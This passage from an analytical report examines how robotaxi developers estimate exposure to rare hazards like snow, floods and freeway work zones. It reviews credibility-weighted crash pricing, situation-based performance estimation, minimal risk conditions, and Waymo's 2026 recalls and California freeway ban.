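A company can also begin with a small fleet and relax its restrictions as evidence arrives, but a small fleet gathers evidence about rare conditions slowly. With 1,500 vehicles each driving 10 hours a day, it would meet a condition that occurs once every 100,000 driving hours about 55 times a year. To show with 95% confidence that the ADS mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these encounters, the company would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take about 55 years.

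## Do exposure estimates hold in new places and over time?

A single fleet may need decades to encounter a rare condition often enough for a reliable estimate, so a developer has good reason to reuse data from other cities and earlier years. But in a new city or a later year, the condition may be more or less common, it may look different, or the ADS may handle it better or worse.

### What can change

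The frequency of a hazardous condition can change when a robotaxi service expands to a new city. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city served by the US robotaxi company Waymo. If hours of snowy driving rise in proportion to snowfall, an estimate of snow exposure based on Nashville would be less than a tenth of the true figure for Denver.

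The estimate also depends on the period the logs cover. Metzger reported in the newspaper Westword that Waymo's first winter of testing in Denver was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century. Logs from that winter would understate exposure to snow. Logs from established cities can also miss storms. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company stopped rides there in November before stormy weather. Such a pause keeps the storms out of its driving data.

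Snow also changes how familiar objects look. SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming* cites Koopman's example of signs and lane markings partly covered by snow, which an ADS may misread unless its developer has trained it on them. A car passes just as many stop signs in winter, so the exposure estimate for stop signs still holds, but a failure rate measured on clean signs no longer applies.

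Finally, the ADS can change while the roads and weather stay the same. Waymo is adding wipers and stronger heaters to its sensors, so a new vehicle may fail less often than an old one in the same snow. A software update can also raise or lower the conditional failure rate.

The following example uses invented numbers for an ADS that fails dangerously once per million hours outside snow.

| Case | Share of driving in snow | Failures per million hours in snow | Average failures per million hours |
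|---|---|---|---|
| Original city | 0.5% | 40 | 1.2 |
| New city, similar snow | 5% | 40 | 3.0 |
| New city, snow covers more signs | 5% | 100 | 6.0 |
| The same city after a software update | 5% | 20 | 2.0 |

A company that recorded only the average couldn't tell which of these changes had occurred. A company can use weather records to correct the share of driving in snow before the first car arrives, but it has to test the current software in similar snow to correct the failure rate.

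### Using old crash data in a new city

Insurers have to set a price before a robotaxi service has any record in a city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes a way to combine data from the cities a company already serves. The study uses 648 crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, all with the ADS engaged.

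The federal reports don't include mileage. Waymo had published a total of 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, and announced 200 million in February 2026. From these milestones, Jang estimates that the four fleets drove about 116 million miles during the study period. (Waymo's total has since grown to 270 million miles through June 2026.)

Jang first applies a standard actuarial method called credibility weighting, which combines a city's own crash rate with the average for all the cities:

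Estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

*Z* = miles in the city ÷ (miles in the city + *K*)

*K* is large if each city's rate fluctuates a lot, and small if the cities differ consistently from one another. Jang's results imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so a city needs that much driving before its own record gets half the weight. Austin has only 7.29 million miles, which gives

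*Z* = 7.29 ÷ (7.29 + 56) ≈ 0.115

Estimate = 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1 crashes per million miles.

| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own rate (*Z*) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

Austin's estimated crash rate may be high partly because Jang underestimated the city's mileage. Jang divided the 116 million miles among cities by their shares of Waymo's all-time total. Because Austin's service is young, it probably had a larger share of recent driving than of the all-time total, so its true crash rate would be lower.

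#### Giving more weight to similar cities

A new city has no miles, so *Z* is zero and the basic method gives it the average rate, whether it resembles Phoenix or San Francisco. Jang's refinement gives more weight to similar cities. It divides seven cities into 5,239 map cells and describes each cell by its roads, junctions, population, commuting habits, land use and past fatal crashes. A small neural network learns to place cells close together if human drivers crash at similar rates in them. A city's position is the average of its cells' positions, and the similarity of two cities falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between their positions grows. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, while Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix.

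Jang then models the crash rate as

log(rate) = baseline + road and weather effects + city effect + software version effect + city–version interaction

and assumes that similar cities tend to have similar city effects. The model's predictions for three new cities, in crashes per million miles, are:

| City | Most similar city served | Median prediction | 95% interval | Median after a million miles with no crashes | Median after a million miles with three crashes |
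|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 | 0.30 | 2.13 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 | 0.65 | 1.76 |

The first million miles change Miami's estimate the most because its initial interval is the widest, while Denver's moves the least.

All three medians are well below Phoenix's 2.9, the lowest rate in the cities already served, probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the software version effect. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, this effect is 1.81 on the logarithmic scale, so including it would multiply the predictions by e^1.81, or about 6. The medians would then be roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver, much closer to Waymo's rates elsewhere. An insurer who relied on the published medians would probably charge far too little.

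#### Does similarity improve the prediction?

Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, scoring the predictions by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. Using one common rate for all cities scored −133.2 in total. A model that let cities differ but ignored their similarity scored −28.2, and the model that learned similarity from maps scored −30.2. Allowing for differences between cities therefore greatly improved the predictions, but comparing their maps added no measurable benefit.

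Jang attributes this to the small number of cities. In simulations, the learned similarity had an 80% chance of outperforming a simpler distance measure once there were about twelve cities. Those simulations assume that crash rates follow the learned similarity. There is some reason to doubt this in the existing data, where Austin and Phoenix have a similarity score of 0.91 but the highest and lowest crash rates of the four cities.

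Jang acknowledges other limits. The federal data include crashes regardless of fault, at roughly ten times the rate of liability claims. The model does not account for severity, and the map features may miss hazards that affect an ADS more than a human driver, such as construction zones.

A more basic problem for choosing an ODD is that the model's weather terms cover only rain and fog, not snow, so its prediction for Denver relies heavily on two cities with little snow. Even the effect of rain is very uncertain, estimated at 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.41, down from 0.5 before the model used any data. A crash rate per mile also combines how often a vehicle meets each condition with how well it handles that condition, so a developer can't use the rate to decide which conditions to exclude.

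### Estimating frequency and performance separately

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep the two quantities apart. Their method evaluates one machine-learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, which can run in "shadow mode" without controlling the car. It works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a few features of the surroundings, such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. Each combination is a situation, so these three features produce eight.
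2. The software counts how often each value of a feature occurs, then multiplies the resulting probabilities to estimate how often the vehicle meets each situation.
3. It keeps a separate count of the component's successes and failures in each situation.
4. If the current situation is uncertain, the software divides each new result among the possibilities. When rain is 80% likely, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.
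5. To estimate overall performance, it weights the success rate in each situation by that situation's estimated frequency.

After *r* successes and *s* failures, and with no earlier evidence either way, the estimated probability of success and its uncertainty are

Success = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

A component that has failed in its only test therefore gets an estimated success rate of one in three, with an uncertainty of 0.67. As results accumulate, the uncertainty approaches zero.

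The multiplication in step 2 assumes that the features are independent, so it would underestimate how often rain and high wind coincide.

#### The experiments

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimated rates converged towards the true ones but remained more uncertain in rare situations. This simulation tests whether the method works when its assumptions hold, because the failure rates were constant and the software always had correct information about the situation.

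They then tested the object detector YOLOv12 on 10,000 images from a public collection of driving scenes and measured its recall, the share of people in the images that it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
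| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog is not visible in the overall figure. Herd and colleagues suggest improving the detector where recall is low and the evidence is strong, and testing more where the evidence is weak. Because the data include only 22 people in foggy scenes at dawn or dusk, they would restrict the system in those conditions or collect more data.

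Combining all the situations gave a recall of 0.653, the same as pooling the images, because the situation frequencies came from the same collection. The combined estimate was about 21 times as uncertain because it also accounted for sparsely tested situations and errors in the frequencies.

The separate estimates would be more useful in a new city. Suppose 90% of the pedestrians a vehicle encounters are in clear daylight, 9% on rainy nights and 1% in fog at dawn or dusk, giving an expected recall of 0.64. If the shares in another city are 60%, 30% and 10%, expected recall falls to 0.59 with the same detector. Herd and colleagues didn't test a move between cities, and the calculation assumes that fog and pedestrians look the same in both.

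#### Errors in identifying the situation

The method's estimates can be wrong if the software misidentifies the weather. When Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daytime results into snowy or foggy situations, the estimates for bad weather became too optimistic, particularly in fog, which had few real results to offset the mislabelled ones. They consider the method robust to moderate mislabelling because the ranking of situations by risk did not change.

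Keeping the order isn't enough if the developer has to compare recall with a limit. Moving only 1% of the clear-daytime results into the foggy category would add about 28 successes and 15 failures, raising estimated recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowering its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03. Step 4 could cause the same error if the software assigned fog a 1% probability throughout every clear day. A developer would need to check the results for rare conditions individually, or count only those where the situation is certain.

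The number of situations also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with three values each would produce 59,049 combinations, most of them without data. Herd and colleagues propose grouping situations in a hierarchy but leave this for future work. Their overall estimate also omits any condition missing from the list.

### Waymo's extension to winter weather

In Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), published that October, the company describes four steps for adding winter weather to its service.

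The first step is to understand the condition. Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, on roads that may be ploughed, slushy or icy. It had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The second step is to design a system that works across cities. Its sensors are heated and self-cleaning, and its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice and slows the vehicle when the tyres lose grip.

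Waymo then validates the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Closed courses let engineers test a loss of grip on ice, and simulation lets them study events too rare to wait for, such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Finally, once the system meets Waymo's safety framework, Waymo expands the service, with guidelines for when vehicles will operate in local conditions.

This account covers appearance and performance in some detail, but gives no figures for how much snow the vehicles would meet or how often they could acceptably fail. The mileage is also too small to establish a low crash rate by itself. If Waymo had driven 50,000 snowy miles without a crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on its crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, more than ten times the average in Jang's data. The company would therefore have to rely mainly on closed courses and simulation.

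#### What has happened since

By early September 2025, before Waymo published the four steps, one of its managers had told Boston officials that the company had not validated driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025). In February 2026, Waymo was still validating its sixth-generation system in snowy cities (Waymo, 2026). In March, it released footage from six places, and PhillyVoice reported that the company was adjusting its winter operations, including how it charges the cars in freezing temperatures.

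Denver's mild winter had limited testing there. Waymo told Denver7 that the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns, including in Minneapolis snowstorms. Driving in Minneapolis may improve performance in Denver if the snow is similar, but it can't be used to estimate how many hours of snow the Denver fleet will encounter.

Waymo (2026) announced in July that driverless operation would soon begin in Denver, initially for employees. The public service opened on 1 September with dozens of vehicles covering 60 square miles (Prentzel, 2026). The vehicles have improved sensor cleaning for snow, but according to TNW, Waymo didn't say whether they would carry passengers when it snows. Opening a service in a snowy city therefore doesn't show that its ODD includes snow.

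Waymo's announcements from late September to late October cover new airports, vehicles and service areas, but not driverless service in snow. On 10 November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described the Detroit winter as a future test. Experts cited in Hughes's *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (2026) expect snow to require more training data and time, but don't consider it insurmountable. Waymo hopes to carry its first passengers in Toronto in 2028.

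### Which evidence survives a software update

An update can make a record of past performance obsolete without affecting the weather. Developers therefore need to consider each type of evidence separately.

| Evidence | Can developers reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Weather records and maps | Yes, while the service keeps similar routes and hours and the records remain up to date |
| Sensor recordings | Yes, as test inputs for the new software, if the sensors are similar |
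| Frequency of cut-ins and hard braking | Only if the update leaves the driving style much the same |
| Crash and failure rates of the old version | Only as a starting assumption, unless engineers show that the change can't affect them |

Recordings are more useful for testing perception than for testing planning. Engineers can check whether new software detects a pedestrian in an old recording. But if the software would have braked earlier than the recorded vehicle did, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, so they need a simulation or a new drive.

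Jang assumes that the crash rate could change with each software release, but public data are little help in measuring such changes. The crash reports name only three versions, and Waymo's published mileage doesn't show how far each one drove. In Jang's model, the main version crashes about 14 times as often as an older one, but this may only be because it did most of the driving.

CUBICS has the opposite weakness, because it gives old and new results equal weight. Suppose an old version failed in 100 of 10,000 encounters with snow, and an update raises the true failure rate from 1% to 5%. After 1,000 more encounters and 50 more failures, the method would estimate

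(150 + 1) ÷ (11,000 + 2) ≈ 1.4%.

If engineers gave the old results only 1% of their original weight, they would count as 1 failure in 100 encounters, and the estimate would be

(51 + 1) ÷ (1,100 + 2) ≈ 4.7%.

Herd and colleagues recognise that outdated results could make their estimates overconfident, and plan to add a way to give those results less weight. The right weight depends on what engineers have changed since. Counting old results at 1% of their original weight would waste good evidence if engineers had changed only the passenger display, but could still be too much if they had replaced the perception software. In either case, engineers can keep the estimate of how often it snows.

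New hardware raises the same problem. Waymo carries passengers in Denver in its newest vehicle, which uses the sixth-generation system, but about 99% of the crashes in Jang's data involve a single fifth-generation version. An analyst can estimate the new vehicles' exposure to snow from decades of Denver snowfall records, but has almost no public data on how often they crash in it.

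## What happens when a dangerous condition arises during a trip?

A road can flood while a robotaxi is on it, even if the ODD excludes flooded roads. The vehicle stays out of the water only if its operator foresees the flood and keeps it away, or if the ADS detects the water in time and responds correctly. Otherwise, the vehicle has to handle a condition that its engineers didn't design it for.

### How much exposure remains

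Suppose a fleet would meet *N* flooded roads a year if nobody restricted it. Planning prevents a share *a* of these encounters, and the ADS detects a share *d* of the rest early enough to respond. In a share *h* of its responses, stopping or turning away is itself dangerous. Then

Dangerous encounters = *N* × (1 − *a*) × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *h*]

With invented values of 100 floods, 80% prevented, 90% of the rest detected and 5% of responses dangerous, the result is

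100 × 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.045) = 2.9 a year.

Without any planning, there would be 14.5 dangerous encounters a year. Even a perfect flood detector combined with the same planning would leave 1 a year, because some of the stops would be dangerous.

The shares probably depend on each other. Planning works best for large storms that forecasters predict, so the floods it misses tend to be sudden and local. These floods also give the ADS the least time to react. A developer who measures *d* on all kinds of floods would therefore overestimate it for the ones the vehicles meet.

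Once a vehicle reaches a flooded underpass, the danger to its passengers depends on how well the ADS handles the water and how bad a failure would be, no matter how rare floods are.

### Keeping the vehicle inside its ODD

Developers use the ODD to limit what they have to prove in a safety case. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, point out that the safety case is complete only if the developer also ensures that the ADS won't exit the ODD. Evidence from dry roads is of little use if the car can drive onto a flooded one. They recommend building the ODD around use cases, because one use case can provide a strategy for a collection of operating conditions. For instance, a shuttle that runs between two warehouses on a private road needs no separate plan for motorway traffic, unlit country lanes or school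 crossings.

How a developer can prevent an ODD exit depends on how much warning a condition gives. Some hazards stay in one place, so the developer can exclude them by location. A map that leaves out every underpass with a history of flooding keeps vehicles away from those underpasses in all weather, but it doesn't keep them off a street that floods for the first time.

Other conditions are temporary, but forecasters or road authorities announce them in advance, so the operator can check for them before accepting a trip. If heavy rain is forecast to arrive in 30 minutes and the trip takes 40, the operator can refuse the trip or choose a shorter route. Planned roadworks are easier to predict because the road authority sets the dates, though crews may start early or close a different lane from the one scheduled.

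A few conditions, such as a sinkhole opening in front of the car, give no warning but are extremely rare. The developer may have no way to avoid them and can only argue that exposure is low enough to keep the risk within the acceptance limits. This argument depends entirely on the exposure estimate.

For everything else, the ADS has to monitor conditions and end the trip before it leaves the ODD. Suppose the ODD allows rain of up to 10 mm an hour, and the vehicle needs two minutes to reach a safe stopping place. If the rain is getting heavier by 1 mm an hour each minute, the ADS must start looking for a place when the rain reaches 8 mm an hour. If the rain intensified five times as fast, the ADS would have to start looking as soon as it began to rain.

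### When stopping is dangerous

*Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) discusses the minimal risk condition as a way to keep the ADS inside its ODD. A vehicle that has parked safely before heavy rain arrives doesn't have to drive in it, but the ODD must still cover the drive to the parking place.

California's rules define a minimal risk condition as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when the ADS fails or a human driver doesn't take over on request. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the state's Public Utilities Commission includes this definition, which doesn't mention weather. Waymo says its ADS is also designed to reach such a condition whenever the vehicle encounters anything outside its operating parameters. The software chooses where to stop using live information, such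 as free kerb space and nearby road users, and map data, such as the type of road. It also takes account of parking laws, congestion and the passenger's experience. Waymo uses the same approach for ordinary drop-offs.

A freeway has few good places to stop. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 44 m before braking and another 60 m while braking. If a lorry ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary robotaxi 80 m from the driver, the driver can't stop in time. The hard shoulder is usually better than a traffic lane, but roadworks may occupy it, and a passenger who gets out there is standing next to fast traffic.

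In a flood, a place that was safe when the vehicle stopped can become dangerous. If a car stops in 5 cm of water that is rising by 2 cm a minute, the water will be 30 cm deep after 12.5 minutes. The ADS may be unable to move the car, because the developer has excluded driving through water.

Waymo has a remote assistance team that gives vehicles information and suggestions, an event response team that manages disruptive incidents, and a roadside team that retrieves vehicles. These teams work well for one stranded car, but in a city-wide flood many cars may need them at once, and the water also delays the roadside team.

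Gyllenhammar, Brännström and their colleagues argue that an automated driving system needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because its options depend on which abilities it has lost. A car with a dirty side camera may be able to take the next exit, while one with failing steering may only be able to brake in its lane. Developers could similarly rank responses to bad weather, from continuing to higher ground to stopping in place.

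The hazard analysis should include these stops too. If a fleet meets an excluded kind of rain 1,000 times a year and stops in a traffic lane 2% of the time, the exclusion adds 20 such stops a year. The developer has to compare the risk of these stops with the risk of continuing slowly through the rain.

### Changing the limits while vehicles are driving

An operator can tighten the limits for a few hours without rewriting the ODD. Waymo's California ODD, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles last approved in November 2025, includes freeways, every speed limit, all times of day, and all rain and fog. The only weather it expressly rules out for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo reserves the right to adjust or restrict operations within this ODD at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather.

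This arrangement lets the company react to a storm within minutes, but readers can learn little from the published ODD about where the cars will actually be. It doesn't mention flooded roads or roadworks. Under ISO's convention, a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so a reader who applied that convention would conclude that both are allowed.

#### Estimating safety from current conditions

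The ADS can also restrict itself if it can tell when it is likely to perform poorly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a method for this and apply it to the object detector of an automated valet parking system, which parks a car after the driver leaves it at a drop-off point. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while the car is moving.

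Engineers begin by drawing a graph of what the system must do and which conditions each ability depends on. For example, detecting an obstacle depends on weather, lighting and the angle of the sun. They then take a hazard from HARA, in this case a failure to detect an object properly, and trace its causes and consequences. A fault tree breaks the hazard down into smaller events joined by "and" or "or", until each event corresponds to measurable conditions. Fog affects whether the car detects a pedestrian, a wet surface affects whether it brakes in time, and speed affects both. The method can handle a condition that contributes to risk in two ways because each effect has its own place in the causal chain.

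The engineers set numerical boundaries for each condition. In the valet parking example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm an hour, and the densest class of fog means visibility below 60 m. The engineers then put the conditions into a Bayesian network, a model in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables linked to it. The network also includes uncertainty about the detector, its training data and its testing. While the car is driving, the software enters the current measurements into the network and calculates the probability that the detector is working correctly, along with a variance that measures the uncertainty in that probability.

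A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in other weather and 90% in heavy rain, and the sensors indicate a 70% chance that the rain is heavy. The expected performance is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 99% = 92.7%.

If the developer requires at least 95%, the car should slow down or stop. The long-run frequency of heavy rain hardly matters here, because the sensors measure current conditions. It would serve at most as a starting value before the sensors provide any data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's method supplies the expected performance and its variance, but someone still has to set the minimum acceptable expected performance and the maximum acceptable variance.

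They also used simulated drives to refine the boundaries of the ODD. A decision tree, which repeatedly splits data at the value that best separates good outcomes from bad ones, produced rules for when the car is inside its ODD. Engineers need to check such rules, as the published ones show. Under the same lighting and sun, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is below a limit, so the two contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain. In heavier rain, the rules allow driving only when the fog value is at most 2,615. If this value is visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of boundaries, the rules allow driving in poorer visibility but prohibit it when visibility improves.

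Neither result has an obvious physical explanation. The tree may have been fitted to accidental patterns in a small number of simulated drives. The speeds are also odd for a car park, since the EU limits automated valet parking to 30 km/h. The example shows a way to learn ODD limits from data, but a developer shouldn't adopt these particular limits.

Any runtime method also depends on what its sensors can measure. A rain sensor does not directly measure the depth of water in the next underpass, and a car that has never recorded a certain type of closure may misinterpret it with high confidence.

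### Waymo's restrictions in 2026

Waymo tightened its operating limits several times in 2026, each time after its vehicles had got into difficulty.

| Date | What happened | Restriction that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, vehicles drove into planned freeway closures in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 20 April | An empty vehicle drove into floodwater in San Antonio | Waymo excluded more locations and weather conditions |
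| 18 May | Seven vehicles entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving until late June |
| 5 and 6 November | Three vehicles entered a freeway closure, and another tried to pass police holding back traffic | California banned driverless freeway driving, and Waymo then paused it everywhere |
| 18 November | Vehicles got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco | Waymo paused its Bay Area service |

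#### The San Antonio flood

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle in San Antonio detected water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and continued at reduced speed. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, as WDBO reported. The fault lay in how the ADS responded after detecting the water, so better flood detection alone would not have helped.

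There was also some reason to expect the flood. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and another empty Waymo had been rescued from high water in the city on 4 April. Waymo's filing doesn't include that incident, and the defect described there applies only to higher-speed roads.

On the day of the April 20 incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with "an elevated risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed roadway". FOX 4's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that it also suspended its San Antonio service. Electrek (2026) reported in May that Waymo expected to resume service there after reviewing its flood monitoring.

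The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and doesn't necessarily take vehicles off the road. The interim remedy here was the narrower scope of operation, which every affected vehicle had received before the company decided on the recall. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development.

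Waymo's wording shows that it based the restriction on exposure, since it excluded the times and places where a vehicle was more likely to encounter deep water. But the filing doesn't state how likely an encounter had to be before Waymo excluded a road, or how the company estimated that likelihood.

#### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The six Phoenix incidents the following April involved planned closures, and the vehicles drove past the closure signs on the ramps. An operator with an accurate closure schedule could have routed them elsewhere. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

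In the incidents of 18 May, by contrast, seven vehicles drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A closure schedule might not have prevented this, because a vehicle can legitimately use a freeway with only one lane closed.

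Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. It covered 3,871 vehicles, all those with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dated 17 June, lists the freeway restriction as the interim measure. The remedy then combined several kinds of protection:

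- Operational changes helped Waymo identify planned construction zones and keep vehicles out of them.
- New software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards.
- A vehicle that detected it might be in a construction zone would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles.
- Remote staff could do more to help a vehicle that had entered one.

Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last vehicles received the new software. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July, perhaps because testing resumed before public service did.

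Twelve of the 13 incidents in Waymo's account happened on two days, probably because vehicles with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. An estimate of how often the ADS mishandles closures would therefore be based on closer to a handful of independent observations than to 13.

#### California's ban and the November recalls

The problem continued after the remedy. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation, including testing, on every freeway in the state, effective 11 November.

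The DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the corrective actions after May. According to Popa, the ban will last until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Because this condition concerns performance, Waymo couldn't satisfy it just by showing that its cars rarely encounter work zones.

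The ban became public on 17 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its other markets too. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations". Waymo's vehicles still provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Some of these presumably replace freeway trips, which reduces exposure to high-speed work zones but increases exposure to junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. The overall effect on the safety of passengers and other road users depends on how the ADS performs in both settings.

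On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerns vehicles that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Its documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo still had no final remedy on 30 November, so the vehicles stay off freeways.

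The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The same article mentions a separate NHTSA inquiry into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, mostly after Waymo had reported fixing the problem. A completed update is therefore weak evidence that a condition is safe to allow again until vehicles with the new software have encountered it many times.

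Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, but 11 incidents are too few to establish that the risk is low. Even if the incidents were independent, this record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 24% chance of a collision in each one, since 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05.

Calculating a failure rate from the number of incidents also requires knowing how many closures the fleet encountered. The vehicles failed at 1 in 1,000 closures if they encountered 11,000 in those 40 days, but at 1 in 20 if they encountered only 220. Neither Waymo's spring and summer recall filings nor its California ODD statement includes an estimate of how often its vehicles encounter closed lanes or flooded roads. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company underestimated its exposure to work zones, overestimated how well the ADS would handle them, or allowed freeway driving without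 making either estimate.

An approved type of road contained a condition that the ADS handled badly. Under the California ODD, a vehicle in a closed freeway lane hadn't necessarily left its ODD, so a monitor that checked only the listed limits (road type, speed, weather and area) would have raised no alarm. The incidents don't show that Waymo's vehicles are worse than human drivers on freeways. People drive into work zones too, and a comparison would need the rate for each on similar roads.

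#### The Bay Area flood pause

Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. One Waymo blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo paused its service in the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. and hadn't resumed it by 3 p.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, a summary of press reports.

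The two cars in San Francisco didn't necessarily have the defect seen in San Antonio. The spring recall concerned cars that slow down but don't stop for deep water on higher-speed roads, and the reports don't establish what the San Francisco cars detected or how they responded. A car can also block a junction by stopping correctly at the edge of a flood.

Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Reducing the fleet lowers the total number of encounters with floods, but not the chance that each remaining car will have one. If a company cuts its fleet from 500 cars to 100 and each has a 2% chance of meeting deep water that morning, the expected number of encounters falls from 10 to 2. Keeping the remaining cars away from low-lying streets would also lower the 2% risk that passengers in each car face.

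Pausing the service doesn't immediately remove the risk from flooding. Vehicles already carrying passengers have to finish their trips or find somewhere to stop, and empty ones have to drive back to a depot or park on streets that may flood later. The operator has to pause the service early enough for the last car to get off the road before the water arrives. If clearing the road takes 45 minutes and the streets can flood within 20 minutes of a cloudburst, it is too late to pause the service when the first flooded street is reported.
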